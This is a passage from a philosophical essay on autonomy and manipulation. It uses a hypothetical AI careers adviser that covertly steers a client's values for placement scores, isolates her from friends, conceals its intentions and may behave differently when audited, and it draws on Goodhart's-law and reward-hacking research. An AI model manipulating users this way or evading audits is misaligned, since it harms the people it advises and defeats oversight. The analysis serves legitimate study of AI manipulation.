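Everyone depends on other people to some extent, so Oshana proposes three questions for identifying the serious cases. Which areas of the person's life are insecure? How hard would it be to challenge the insecurity? What might the person lose by trying? She applies them to hotel maids, waitresses and other low-paid workers, who often can't risk resisting the people with power over them.

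Suppose Mara now asks nobody else for career advice. She can't find out how the operator scores the adviser, and she has nobody to complain to if its advice is bad. Her career is one of the areas Oshana considers significant. The other two questions are harder to answer. Mara can close the conversation whenever she likes without being punished, and she would lose only a confidant who knows her well. But she can't challenge a selection method she doesn't know about.

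Mara is therefore a borderline case for Oshana, and much better off than the slave or the maid. Her contentment doesn't affect the result on Oshana's view, unlike in the tests of her mind. The operator's motives don't affect it either. Versions A and C come out the same because an adviser that steers her for her own good leaves her with no more control than one that steers her for a firm.

### Westlund on answering for oneself

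Andrea Westlund denies that subordination is enough to take away someone's autonomy. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. One is prepared to listen and respond to critics, even if they never convince her, and the other isn't. Westlund thinks only the first is autonomous, because autonomous people hold themselves answerable for the commitments that guide their actions.

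This takes more than skill in argument. *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar* (Westlund, 2011) says that deeply deferential people may be quite able to examine objections and defend themselves, but they don't expect themselves to do so. They hear a challenge as addressed through them to somebody else. Mara would be like this if, when a friend asked why she was giving up music, she could only tell the friend to ask the adviser.

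Westlund thinks too much confidence can undermine autonomy, just as too little can, because answerable people are open to finding that they can't defend what they value. An adviser that builds up Mara's self-worth could therefore undermine her autonomy by making her too confident.

It's less clear that this condition lies outside Mara's head. Westlund calls it relational because holding oneself answerable means seeing oneself as one responsible person among others. But the dialogue can be with "real or imagined others", and Khader classes the view as internalist because it doesn't require answering to anyone who exists. Diana Meyers, in Veltman and Piper's collection, argues that if inner dialogue is enough, people have no independent check on the objections they raise against themselves or on the quality of their replies. People in the grip of a set of values would probably remain so. Meyers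 thinks Westlund must either require actual conversations, which Westlund considers too demanding, or stop claiming to explain why such people lack autonomy.

Westlund accepts part of this consequence. She says people who live where nobody questions their values can still be autonomous if they are open to rethinking those values. Natalie Stoljar replies in *Answerability* that being answerable may be enough for moral responsibility but isn't enough for autonomy.

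### Garnett on foreign wills

In *Freedom and Indoctrination*, Garnett says that manipulated people lack "social autonomy", which is freedom from subjection to foreign wills. An influencer can get someone to do something without subjecting them, provided that they could understand the influencer's intention and means, and wouldn't reject the intention if they knew about it. Most people welcome rational persuasion, so it doesn't usually subject them to anyone. But if a believer cares more about keeping her faith than about following the evidence, forcing her to listen to good arguments for atheism does subject her to a foreign will.

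So far, the adviser could pass by getting Mara to approve of being steered, as it did with Christman's later test. Garnett blocks this with a recursive clause: her failure to reject the intention counts only if it isn't itself the result of subjection. Applied to Mara, the clause works like this:

1. Mara learns everything and doesn't reject the adviser's plan to get her into the job.
2. But the adviser produced this tolerance by teaching her to think of good advice as coaching. So one asks whether she would reject its plan to do that.
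3. If she would accept that plan only because of some earlier influence, one asks the same question about the earlier influence.

The questions stop at an attitude that the adviser didn't produce. Before the adviser influenced her, Mara would probably have rejected a plan to turn her away from music for a firm's benefit. If the questions never lead to a definite answer, the condition isn't met and she counts as subject to the adviser's will.

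The clause also covers gradual steering. At 10 on her scale from music to income, Mara approves of moving to 15, but the clause requires her to accept the adviser's intention to take her to 50. This assumes that the adviser was aiming at 50 from the start. A system that only improved its score one conversation at a time might not have been. Version B can fail too, because Mara may welcome reasons and still reject a plan to select them for the firm's benefit.

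Subjection is greater the more strongly the target would reject the intention, the more the influence raises the probability of the intended result, and the more specific that result is. Garnett uses the last two factors to explain what is wrong with indoctrination. Teachers at his imaginary Indoctrination High instil a fixed set of doctrines that no evidence can shake. Teachers at Enlightened College present everything as provisional and train pupils to criticise it. Both schools shape their pupils, but the college's teachers want pupils to believe whatever turns out to be true, which is a less specific aim, and they can't reliably predict what that will be. The college's graduates are therefore much less subject to their teachers' wills.

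Mara is as open-minded as a graduate of Enlightened College, but that doesn't settle her case, because open-mindedness protects people only by making them hard to predict. Garnett discusses Mele's example of Diana, a supremely intelligent being who designs a zygote so that the man it becomes will perform a certain act thirty years later. Diana can leave him free to revise his attitudes because she knows how he will revise them. Ordinary manipulators can't predict this, and Garnett thinks that in the real world, making someone's attitudes rigid is probably the only way to control them over the long term. Mara's adviser may be an exception. It doesn't need Diana's foresight, because it can detect where a conversation has gone wrong and adjust its approach the next evening.

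### Changing the relations instead

An influencer that can't meet a relational condition by changing Mara's attitudes can try changing her relationships.

The adviser could begin by making Mara less reliant on other people for advice. It is available at midnight, never gets bored, and sympathises when she says that her bandmates are exhausting. After a year, she rarely discusses her future with anyone else. Under the causal view, this is not a problem as long as she can still reflect. She also still satisfies Westlund's condition, because she is willing to answer critics, although she no longer meets any. But she is less likely to count as autonomous on Oshana's view, because she has become more dependent on the adviser and would find it harder to leave.

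The adviser could then act as Mara's critic by playing a disappointed bandmate. She takes the objections seriously and replies in her own words. The adviser starts with objections she can already answer and keeps the harder ones until it has helped her find an answer. This satisfies Westlund's condition, and perhaps also the stricter version that requires actual conversations. To rule out this case, the condition would have to require critics whose objections the adviser doesn't choose.

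Mara's friends could be such critics, unless the adviser influences them as well. If it has already shifted their standards, they will ask her only the questions they still think are worth asking. Mara would then pass even the stricter version, because she answers to several real people who care about her. Oshana's test also becomes harder to apply, because Mara seems to have plenty of people to turn to. She should still fail it, since the adviser has more power over her than before, but an assessor might not notice that power. However, one stubborn friend who never uses the adviser could still ask the questions the others no longer ask.

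The adviser's best way to pass Oshana's test is to leave. By the end of the two years, Mara still wants the job without its help. Her salary also makes her more financially secure than a touring musician who is behind on her rent, and Oshana regards financial security as a protection against other people's control. So once the adviser has gone, Mara may be more autonomous by Oshana's standard than if it had never steered her. Oshana can say that Mara lacked autonomy while she depended on the adviser, but this doesn't count against the preference she has after it leaves.

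None of these moves defeats Garnett's account. He says that parents who instil an aversion to throwing food are dictating their child's behaviour far into the future, and the adviser's influence likewise lasts after it leaves. If it works through Mara's friends, they are another means by which it influences her. It could make her less subject to its will by aiming at something vaguer, such as any steady job, or it could choose clients who wouldn't have minded its plan. Either option would leave the partner firm with fewer recruits. The adviser can also conceal its intention, which doesn't change whether Mara is subject to its will but may prevent anyone from finding out.

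### Khader's objection

Constitutive views may harm the people they are meant to help. Khader imagines Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour, who spends a lot of time and money on her appearance and takes care to seem agreeable because her career would suffer otherwise. On a constitutive view, her social position makes her less autonomous than her more privileged colleagues, however carefully she has thought about her choices. If autonomy entitles people to run their own lives, this view implies that she has a weaker claim to run hers than her colleagues have to run theirs.

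The usual argument against coercing people for their own good is that it violates their autonomy. Khader points out that this argument is weaker for people who supposedly have little autonomy to violate. And if opportunities are part of autonomy, forcing Lydia to accept opportunities she doesn't want could even count as making her more autonomous. Others could also easily overlook what she would lose, although she probably knows that better than anyone else.

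Oshana, who defends the view, replies that oppression reduces people's autonomy and that a concept does nothing to them. Khader answers that people use concepts to justify what they do, and that philosophers have some choice about which to adopt. Stoljar, another defender, says the view supports offering opportunities but not forcing people to take them. But the usual reason for not forcing people is respect for their autonomy, and some opportunities are easiest to secure by coercion. Khader's example is the opportunity to avoid rubella, which compulsory vaccination secures best.

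Catriona Mackenzie divides autonomy into three dimensions. Self-determination includes having opportunities, self-governance is the skills to make and carry out decisions, and self-authorization is seeing oneself as entitled to decide. On this view, Lydia can lack opportunities and still be able to govern herself. Khader agrees that this separates opportunities from self-governance, but says Mackenzie still has to explain why self-governance should take priority when the two conflict. Khader would prefer to say that social conditions enable autonomy, and to describe missing opportunities as such rather than as a lack of autonomy.

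Garnett's account is less exposed to this objection. He presents social autonomy as an ingredient of a good life, not directly as the basis of anyone's rights, so others don't gain the right to decide for someone who has little of it. Overruling Lydia would also usually subject her to one more foreign will.

In Mara's case, people can act on the diagnosis without overruling her. If the operator had to stop scoring the adviser on placements, she would be freer of the adviser's influence and could still take the job. Khader would have no obvious reason to object, though she might say that Mara's dependence is bad even if we don't call it a loss of autonomy.

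### A loss of autonomy or a risk of one

A second Mara might rely just as heavily on an adviser who never steers her, and come to want the same job after a bad year on tour. Oshana would judge both women the same way, just as she holds that it doesn't matter whether the slave's master ever uses his power. This is defensible as a claim about how they live, since each is exposed to an influence she couldn't easily detect or challenge. But it would be odd to say the second Mara's preference isn't her own when her adviser had nothing to do with it.

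The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Oshana's theory is about whether a person's life as a whole is autonomous, and that someone who lacks autonomy in this sense may still be autonomous with respect to a particular desire. Dependence on an adviser is therefore a risk factor when judging whether a preference is the person's own. It shows that the adviser was in a position to choose the preference, but doesn't show that the adviser did so.

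Garnett's account does distinguish the two women, because nobody is subject to a foreign will unless someone has actually got them to do something. It also gives the critic of endorsement an independent reason to object when another party has chosen the outcome, because a good life includes a certain independence from other people's control. Garnett says that moral responsibility doesn't require social autonomy, and ownership may not require it either. But if people care about ownership partly because they don't want to carry out somebody else's plan, the first Mara has lost something that the second has kept. Neither woman could detect the difference by examining her own mind, because it lies in what her adviser was trying to do.

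## Defining manipulation by the influencer's aims or care

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example to argue that deliberately influencing someone's choices can be wrong even though some influence is inevitable. Passengers on a crowded subway car can't help bumping into each other. Jones and a rival are both on their way to a job interview, and Jones bumps the rival, who is standing by the door, onto the platform just as the door closes. A clumsy stranger could have given the rival the same push, but Jones did it to get rid of him.

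Mara's case is similar. A bandmate might have happened to mention money after a bad rehearsal and been warmer when Mara sounded practical. If an influencer can produce every feature of the target that a test examines, the difference between manipulation and other influence may be why the influencer chose this influence and not another. Defining manipulation this way would also give historical tests the separate account of manipulation they need, and Frankfurt could accept the definition without giving up his view of ownership.

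### Leading people astray by one's own standards

In a 1996 paper, Robert Noggle compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that someone else can operate. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should fit what the person thinks they have reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. Noggle defines manipulation as trying to move a person's levers away from these ideal settings.

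People disagree about the ideal, though, so Noggle has to decide whose version counts. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, explains why Noggle chooses the influencer's. An objective standard seems unpromising to Noggle because reasonable people differ over whether, say, a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance. He rejects the target's standard because influencers often don't know it and so couldn't tell whether they were manipulating anyone. Using the influencer's standard also makes manipulation resemble lying, since whether a statement is a lie depends on whether the speaker believes it to be false.

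A problem with this account is that it implies sincere people can't manipulate. Noggle accepts that a racist who stirs up racial fear isn't acting manipulatively if he really thinks his listeners ought to be afraid. Werner tests this with the example of Egon, who is convinced that other people's minds are in their ideal state when they serve him. Egon deceives people and plays on their feelings whenever it suits him, but the account doesn't count this as manipulation because he isn't leading them away from what he considers ideal for them. Occasionally, sympathy leads him to treat someone honestly, against his own interests. By his standards he is then leading that person astray, so the account has to call his honesty manipulative.

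Pressure raises a different problem. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Mark, a terrible cook who tells his wife Carola that he'll hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he made. This looks like manipulation, but it isn't obvious that Mark is trying to give her a false belief or an inappropriate emotion.

In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Noggle tries to cover both kinds of case by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty state of mind, while pressure induces akrasia, or acting against one's better judgment, as when Carola gives in though she thinks she shouldn't. But she might reasonably decide that a bad lunch is worth accepting to keep the peace. She would then have made no mistake, yet Mark still seems to have manipulated her. The newer account also gives less weight to the influencer's opinions. Werner observes that it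 seems neutral about whose perspective determines what counts as a mistake.

### Reasons as a means to something else

Suppose a politician discovers that voters care about the environment. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins, though she doesn't care about it herself. Klenk uses this case against Noggle's early account, because the voters have accepted sound arguments for a true conclusion, and their beliefs, desires and emotions are as they should be. Gorin can more easily explain why the politician is manipulative, because he defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Her arguments were good, but she would have argued just as hard for coal if the polls had favoured it.

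Bělohrad (2019), in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, thinks Noggle can answer Gorin's challenge, and holds that manipulators always deceive people about their intentions. But a teenager who nags his parents for a phone is open about what he wants, and many people would call his nagging manipulative.

Klenk goes further than Gorin and drops the requirement of deliberate failure. In his view manipulation is negligent influence, and the negligence concerns how one influences people, not what one wants from them. A method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to do what they have reason to do because they recognise those reasons. A picture or a display of emotion can qualify as well as an argument. To avoid manipulating someone, an influencer must meet two conditions:

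- If the method hadn't revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen another.
- The method the influencer chooses would in fact reveal reasons to the target.

The politician violates the first condition, because she would have dropped her arguments for anything that won more votes. Klenk compares manipulators to bullshitters in Frankfurt's sense, who don't care whether what they say is true. He doesn't require influencers to care about the target's welfare, so a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a medicine needn't worry about what happens to everyone who reads it. But someone who cares about the outcome and not the method seems manipulative to him, such as a cafeteria manager who places the salad where pupils will take it without thinking.

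Massimo Renzo's account is closer to Gorin's. According to the Stanford entry, he thinks manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they either do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason. Manipulators exploit the target's practical agency, the capacity to deliberate and act on reasons, rather than switching it off. This fits Mara, who did a lot of thinking on the adviser's behalf. But Renzo's account requires more than Klenk's, because an influencer who only wants a vacancy filled may not intend any such interference. The entry also notes that accounts like Gorin's and Renzo's are hard to assess until they specify which kind of reasons matters, since philosophers recognise several, including objective, subjective, moral and prudential ones.

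Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, complains that philosophy still lacks a broad theory of manipulation. His own theory treats manipulation as a cluster concept, covering cases that resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees. These cases share a metaphor he calls mechanification, the idea of operating a person like a machine. An influence fits the metaphor better the more of these features it has: the influencer intends to operate the target this way, gets into the target's head, exploits psychological weaknesses and isn't transparent, and the influence has unwanted effects and departs from what people would expect in the situation. None of these features is necessary, and no sharp line separates manipulation from other influence.

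### Results for the three versions

Several of these accounts require the influencer to have intentions, so we begin with a human adviser whose employer pays him by the same criteria the operator uses to score the AI system. As before, he wants to fill a vacancy in versions A and B. In B he tells her only selected true facts, and in C he uses the methods from A for her own good.

| Account | Version A | Version B | Version C |
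|---|---|---|---|
| Noggle (1996): moves the target away from the influencer's ideals | Yes, unless he thinks her new attitudes are ideal | Yes, if he thinks the missing facts matter | Probably not |
| Noggle (2025): works by inducing a mistake | Yes, if passing moods mislead her | Yes, if she takes the facts for a fair sample | As in A |
| Gorin: deliberately fails to track reasons | Yes | Yes | Unclear: his goal tracks her reasons, but his methods may not |
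| Klenk: careless about revealing reasons | Yes | Yes, if selecting the facts is part of the method | Yes |
| Renzo: exploits her agency so that she falls short | Yes, if he means to distort her thinking | Yes, if he means to stop her weighing the other facts | Yes, if he means her to choose for the wrong reason |
| Cohen: resembles operating a machine | Strongly | Less strongly | Nearly as strongly as A |

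The results for version B are the most useful, because Mara passes a test of reasons-responsiveness there. Under all these accounts, we can object to what the adviser does without claiming that she reasoned badly from what she heard. But under Noggle's newer account the objection depends on Mara making a mistake, and under his older one it depends on what the adviser privately thinks of the facts he left out.

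The accounts disagree more about version C. An adviser who wants Mara to flourish has a good defence if manipulation depends on the outcome the influencer wants for someone. He has hardly any if it depends on the method, because he would have used a bad reason as readily as a good one to bring her to the right job. In a chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Anne Barnhill suggests not getting stuck on definitions at this point. Jongepier and Klenk, in the same book, summarise her advice as finding out which concern lies behind the word "manipulative" and then asking whether influence of that form is a problem. In version C, the concern is about the adviser's method.

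The verdicts are all about the adviser, so none of them settles whether the desire for the job is Mara's own. Showing that his carelessness means the desire isn't hers would require a further argument.

### When the influencer may have no intentions

The adviser in the original example is a computer system, and it's unclear whether it intends anything. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) separates the question of whether people use a technology as a tool for manipulation from the question of whether the technology is itself manipulative.

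Defining manipulation by the influencer's aims is also difficult when the influencer is a person. The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks someone can manipulate if they want their way and are reckless about how they get it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts seem like a manipulative attempt to make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. If Joan can manipulate without a conscious plan, the lack of one doesn't immediately excuse a machine.

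The Stanford entry, revised in March 2026, considers an algorithm that tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever increases some target behaviour, such as buying a product. It may settle on influences that people would call manipulation if a human had chosen them. The entry gives five possible responses:

- Manipulation requires no intention or other state of mind, so the algorithm manipulates.
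- Manipulation requires intent, so the algorithm doesn't manipulate.
- Manipulation in the full sense requires intent, but machines can manipulate in a looser sense, or have influence that is "manipulation-like".
- Manipulation is influence without concern for how it works, so a machine manipulates to the extent that it operates without that concern.
- The algorithm is manipulative because its designer didn't take enough care to prevent it from influencing users manipulatively.

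A definition of manipulation that requires nothing of the influencer's mental state seems too broad. The electromagnetic storm that turned Natalie into a killer changed her values without manipulating her, so the definition needs some condition that distinguishes an adviser from a storm. Requiring intent makes the definition too narrow, because an operator could then avoid the charge of manipulation by automating the influence. The looser sense avoids both problems, but it leaves open whether manipulation in that sense is as serious as the ordinary kind.

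Defining manipulation by carelessness is more promising, though it is odd to criticise a machine for lacking care, since storms lack it too. Klenk's first condition helps because it doesn't really depend on the machine having feelings. We can ask whether the adviser would have chosen another message if this one hadn't revealed a reason. If it picks messages only for their effect on placements, the answer is no. The question doesn't apply to a storm because a storm doesn't select anything.

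Tracing the fault to the designer gives Mara someone to complain about. The operator could have foreseen that a score for lasting placements would reward lasting changes in what people want. But if a different operator had taken every reasonable precaution and its adviser had steered her anyway, nobody would have been careless. Under this option, the influence then wouldn't count as manipulative, even though she would have spent two years of her life the same way. Responsibility can also be spread too thinly to trace the fault to a designer. In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's volume, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt argue that manipulation by systems built to maximise engagement is emergent, something like collective action, and can't be traced to any individual's intentions.

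### Would the adviser have steered her anyway?

Some AI researchers define intent by behaviour so that they don't have to settle whether a machine has a mind. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, call a system manipulative if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change a person, intentionally and covertly. Incentive and intent are separate parts of this definition. The adviser has an incentive to change Mara whenever changing her would raise its placement score, but it might not act on that incentive, since it might never discover how.

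Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test of whether a system intends an effect. Roughly, it does if another action would have served it at least as well had the effect been guaranteed anyway. Someone who opens a window to cool the room has no reason to open it if the room is about to cool by itself, but someone who opens it to hear the birds still has a reason to.

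In Mara's case, suppose the operator awards the adviser 10 points when a client takes a job and keeps it. Steering succeeds 80% of the time, but it needs long conversations, for which the operator deducts 1 point. Ordinary advice succeeds 30% of the time, with no deduction. Steering therefore earns an expected 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 points and ordinary advice 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the adviser steers.

Now suppose that, whatever the adviser said, Mara would come to want the job and approve of wanting it just as often as she does under steering. Ordinary advice would then be worth 8 points, and the adviser would do better to stop steering. So by this test, it had been steering in order to change what she wants and approves of.

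The test can also separate means from side effects. Over the two years, Mara has drifted away from her bandmates. If the drift is a side effect that does nothing for placements, the adviser will keep steering even when the drift is guaranteed. But the drift may be a means, if steering works largely because the bandmates aren't there to argue. In that case, ordinary advice might succeed 75% of the time once the drift is guaranteed.

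| Guaranteed effect | Steering | Ordinary advice | Does the adviser intend the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 3 | – |
| Her desire for the job and her approval of it | 7 | 8 | Yes |
| The drift from her bandmates, if it doesn't help placements | 7 | 3 | No |
| The drift from her bandmates, if it does help | 7 | 7.5 | Yes, as a means |

(All the figures are invented.) In the last row, the adviser intends to isolate Mara although isolation is not part of its scoring rule. The second row guarantees two effects together because if Mara were sure to want the job but not to approve of wanting it, she might soon leave, and the adviser would still have a reason to influence her. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of effects that, if guaranteed together, would make the behaviour pointless.

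The adviser in version C also intends to change what Mara wants. Like the adviser in A, it would stop steering if she were going to want the job anyway. The test identifies steering, which can be benign. One can get closer to Klenk's notion of care by guaranteeing the final result and seeing whether the adviser still helps Mara understand her options. A good careers counsellor would, because she wants her client to understand the choice as well as make it. An adviser scored only on placements would not, and nor would one scored only on Mara's later wellbeing, if understanding her options made no difference to it.

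Trained habits are harder to classify. Suppose training rewarded the adviser for placements until warmth at the right moment became automatic. The adviser might then behave the same way even when told that Mara was certain to take the job. An observer who looked only at its present behaviour would conclude that it doesn't intend to change her, even though training kept the habit because it changes people. One could instead apply the test to the training process, by training a second adviser where placements are guaranteed and checking whether it develops the same habit. This would show what the behaviour was selected for, whether or not the finished system has anything like a purpose.

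### Objective and effect in the EU AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some uses of AI. Its first prohibition covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, "with the objective, or the effect of" materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and so causes them to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. The system must also have caused significant harm, or be reasonably likely to cause it, for the ban to apply.

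"Purposefully" suggests a definition based on the influencer's aims, but the words "or the effect" mean nobody has to prove an aim to distort behaviour. The Act's recitals add that the company providing or using the system needn't have intended the harm. According to the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the ban can cover a system that nobody meant to be manipulative. The system might have learned manipulative techniques from its training data, or because the people whose feedback trains it rated them highly.

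Noggle proposed a similar compromise in 2018, according to Werner. He suggested judging individuals by their own ideals when the question is whether they are guilty of manipulation, and using objective standards for public policy. Werner objects that this splits the concept in two without explaining how the parts are connected. That may not matter much for a regulator, which has to decide what companies may sell and doesn't have to judge whether they are sincere.

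This prohibition probably wouldn't help Mara much. Version A might meet the conditions about technique and distortion, but her new job is respectable and pays better than touring, so a court would struggle to find significant harm. Version C aims to avoid any harm. In version B, a lawyer would also have to show that selecting true facts is a manipulative or deceptive technique, and under the recitals, common and legitimate commercial practices such as lawful advertising aren't in themselves harmful manipulation. In practice, the harm requirement restricts an influencer about as much as a condition on the content of people's values does.

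### Convenient sincerity and private motives

If the test examines the influencer instead of the target, the influencer may be able to pass by changing its own beliefs or aims. The operator could train the adviser on material arguing that steady jobs suit almost everybody. If the system can have beliefs at all, it would then steer Mara sincerely, and on Noggle's early account it would no longer count as manipulating her, even though their conversations would be the same. People do this to themselves when they come to believe in whatever they are paid to sell. Werner regards Egon as an extreme case of this ordinary bias.

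Klenk's account doesn't depend on such beliefs, but the operator could add a filter that blocks every message that doesn't reveal a reason. Then, if any message sent had not revealed a reason, the adviser would have sent a different one. The adviser would still use the placement score to choose among the messages that passed the filter, which is version B. Klenk can reply that this selection is itself a method of influence, and that the adviser is as careless about the selection as it was about single messages. That seems right, but an assessor then has to examine two years of choices together, including the facts that the adviser never mentioned.

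Verification is harder still when the influencer is a person. Noggle concedes that his early account makes it difficult to tell whether someone has acted manipulatively, and he hopes that people will examine their own motives. Werner doubts that even this would work, because influencers who want to know what is ideal for somebody else have to be faithful to their own values while also considering the other person's. Noggle's account gives no method for combining the two.

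An AI adviser is in some ways easier to investigate than a human one. Klenk hopes to identify manipulation with causal models of what an influencer would have done in other circumstances. For a human adviser, this is mostly guesswork, because nobody can rerun his two years with Mara. An auditor with access to the AI system could run copies of it with simulated clients, change the scoring rule or guarantee the placement, and compare their responses. The results would be less informative if the system could recognise an audit and behave differently. Mara can't run any of these tests herself, and the operator has no obvious reason to show her the scoring rule.

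## Which conditions hold when a system optimizes against them

Suppose a procedural test has passed pupils of good teachers and failed victims of cults, and philosophers agree with nearly all its results. Nobody chose the influences in those cases for their ability to pass the test. Mara's adviser is different because its operator keeps whatever behaviour leads to lasting approval of the job. The operator's scoring rewards that approval equally whether or not the way it was produced leaves her governing herself.

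This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. People usually quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Frankfurt would deny that endorsement is a measure of anything else. But anyone applying his test still has to find out whether Mara endorses her desire, and her answer is only a proxy for that.

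### The best of 1,000 policies

A developer has 1,000 candidate policies for an adviser, each a complete rule for what to say in any situation. They differ in how far they leave clients governing themselves, and a test measures this with some error:

score = autonomy + error

In this example, autonomy and error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use a model of this kind for the simplest form of Goodhart's law in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Each score is the sum of autonomy and error, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 policies scores about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. Because autonomy and error vary equally, each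 contributes half of that on average, about 2.3 points.

Using the test was still better than picking a policy at random, which would give an autonomy of 0 on average, though a perfect test would have found a policy with 3.2. Anyone who knows the two distributions can also correct the winner's score by halving it, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this form of the law is the easiest to beat because such a correction is possible.

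Suppose that one of the 1,000 policies includes a trick that makes clients approve of almost anything. The trick adds 10 points to the error and nothing to autonomy. That policy scores about 10 and nearly always wins, but its autonomy is 0 on average, so using the test is no better than picking a policy at random. If the trick also lowers autonomy by 3 points, the policy still scores about 7 and usually wins, so using the test is worse than picking at random.

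*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version for errors that are independent of the true value. If extreme errors are rare enough, as they are under a bell curve, the true value keeps rising with the pass mark. If extreme errors are much more common than that (a heavy tail), and the tail is heavy enough compared with that of the true value, raising the pass mark eventually leaves the true value no higher than average.

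El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. They estimate that when errors have thick tails, even a test with a correlation of 0.99 with the true goal can backfire if people select fewer than the top 14%. In their worst case, the size of the extreme errors depends on the goal itself, and the harm has no limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the assumption that error and goal are independent. Something like this dependence is plausible for advisers, since the methods that most reliably produce approval may also leave people least in charge.

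How heavy the tails are is an empirical question. Kwa and his co-authors examined two reward models, which predict how highly people would rate a chatbot's answers, and found scores consistent with light tails. This is mildly reassuring, but they doubt that the errors are independent of the true value, and reward models measure what people like rather than autonomy.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four forms of the law, and all of them can affect a test of autonomy:

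- Regressional: choosing a high score also means choosing a lucky error, as in the first calculation.
- Extremal: selection leads to cases unlike those in which people saw the test work. Philosophers tried their tests on teachers, hypnotists and brainwashers, and two years of patient, well-timed conversation resembles none of them closely.
- Causal: someone raises the score without raising what it measures, like a teacher who changes the grades. When the adviser treats Mara's wish to play as nostalgia, it removes a doubt without answering it.
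- Adversarial: another party with its own goals exploits the measure. An operator who expects a regulator to ask clients whether they endorse their choices can train its adviser to produce that answer.

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left the adversarial form of Goodhart's law out of its results because the models of the time weren't capable enough to use adversarial strategies. It warned that its findings might break down once models became capable enough.

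### When the system can change who does the judging

The calculation treats clients as fixed, but the adviser changes them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a simple recommender whose suggestions change what its user likes, and find that the strong form of the law can appear even in this simple case. A developer who tested such a system only on records of past behaviour would miss the problem.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) build a general model of such cases in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an AI system's choices. It consists of states of the world, actions, probabilities for how each action changes the state, and one reward function that gives the value of every step. The system looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive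 state, meaning whatever affects how the person evaluates a step. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one cognitive state to another. If no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, the designer must decide which of those functions count.

In their main example, an AI system chooses at each step between showing Bob conspiracy theories and doing nothing. Bob as he naturally is gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to seeing the theories. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives 100 points to seeing more and −100 to being left alone. The totals depend on which Bob does the scoring:

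| Number of steps | Doing nothing | Showing theories, scored by Bob as he is at each step | Showing theories, scored by Bob as he is at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |

If Bob scores each step as it happens, influence loses 100 points at the first step and gains 100 at every later one, so it produces a net gain from the third step. If the final Bob scores every step, it produces a net gain from the first. A test that checks only what Mara endorses after two years resembles the last column.

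Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose. Two more of their cases show problems that Bob's doesn't. In one, adapted from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. In the other, a reader enjoys clickbait but later trusts the site less.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Result for Bob | Main weakness |
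|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Influence, given three steps or more | Rewards turning people into ones who are easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Influence at once | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Nothing, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, keep him one | Locks in early preferences, and pushes Derek into poetry |
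| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become under inaction | Nothing | Can't improve on how people would have developed, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system must leave their development as it would have been | Nothing | Forbids even welcome influence |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Nothing, unless he is already a conspiracy theorist | Chooses clickbait, and can't plan ahead to help |
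| Privileged reward | One version of the person, which the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Somebody has to know which version is right |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that the system could bring about | Nothing | Often allows only inaction |

(UD stands for unambiguous desirability. Every version of the person must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction. Among such policies, the system picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another.)

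They conclude that each objective either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They also argue that existing methods already involve an unstated choice of objective. Recommender systems that learn from clicks optimize something like the real-time objective, and chatbots trained in the usual way on human ratings optimize something like the final one.

ParetoUD becomes stricter as the influencer becomes more capable, because a system that could produce more versions of a person needs more of them to agree. If Mara's adviser could move her to any point on her scale from music to income, it would need agreement from a Mara who cares only about music and one who cares only about money, though it could still help with her tax return.

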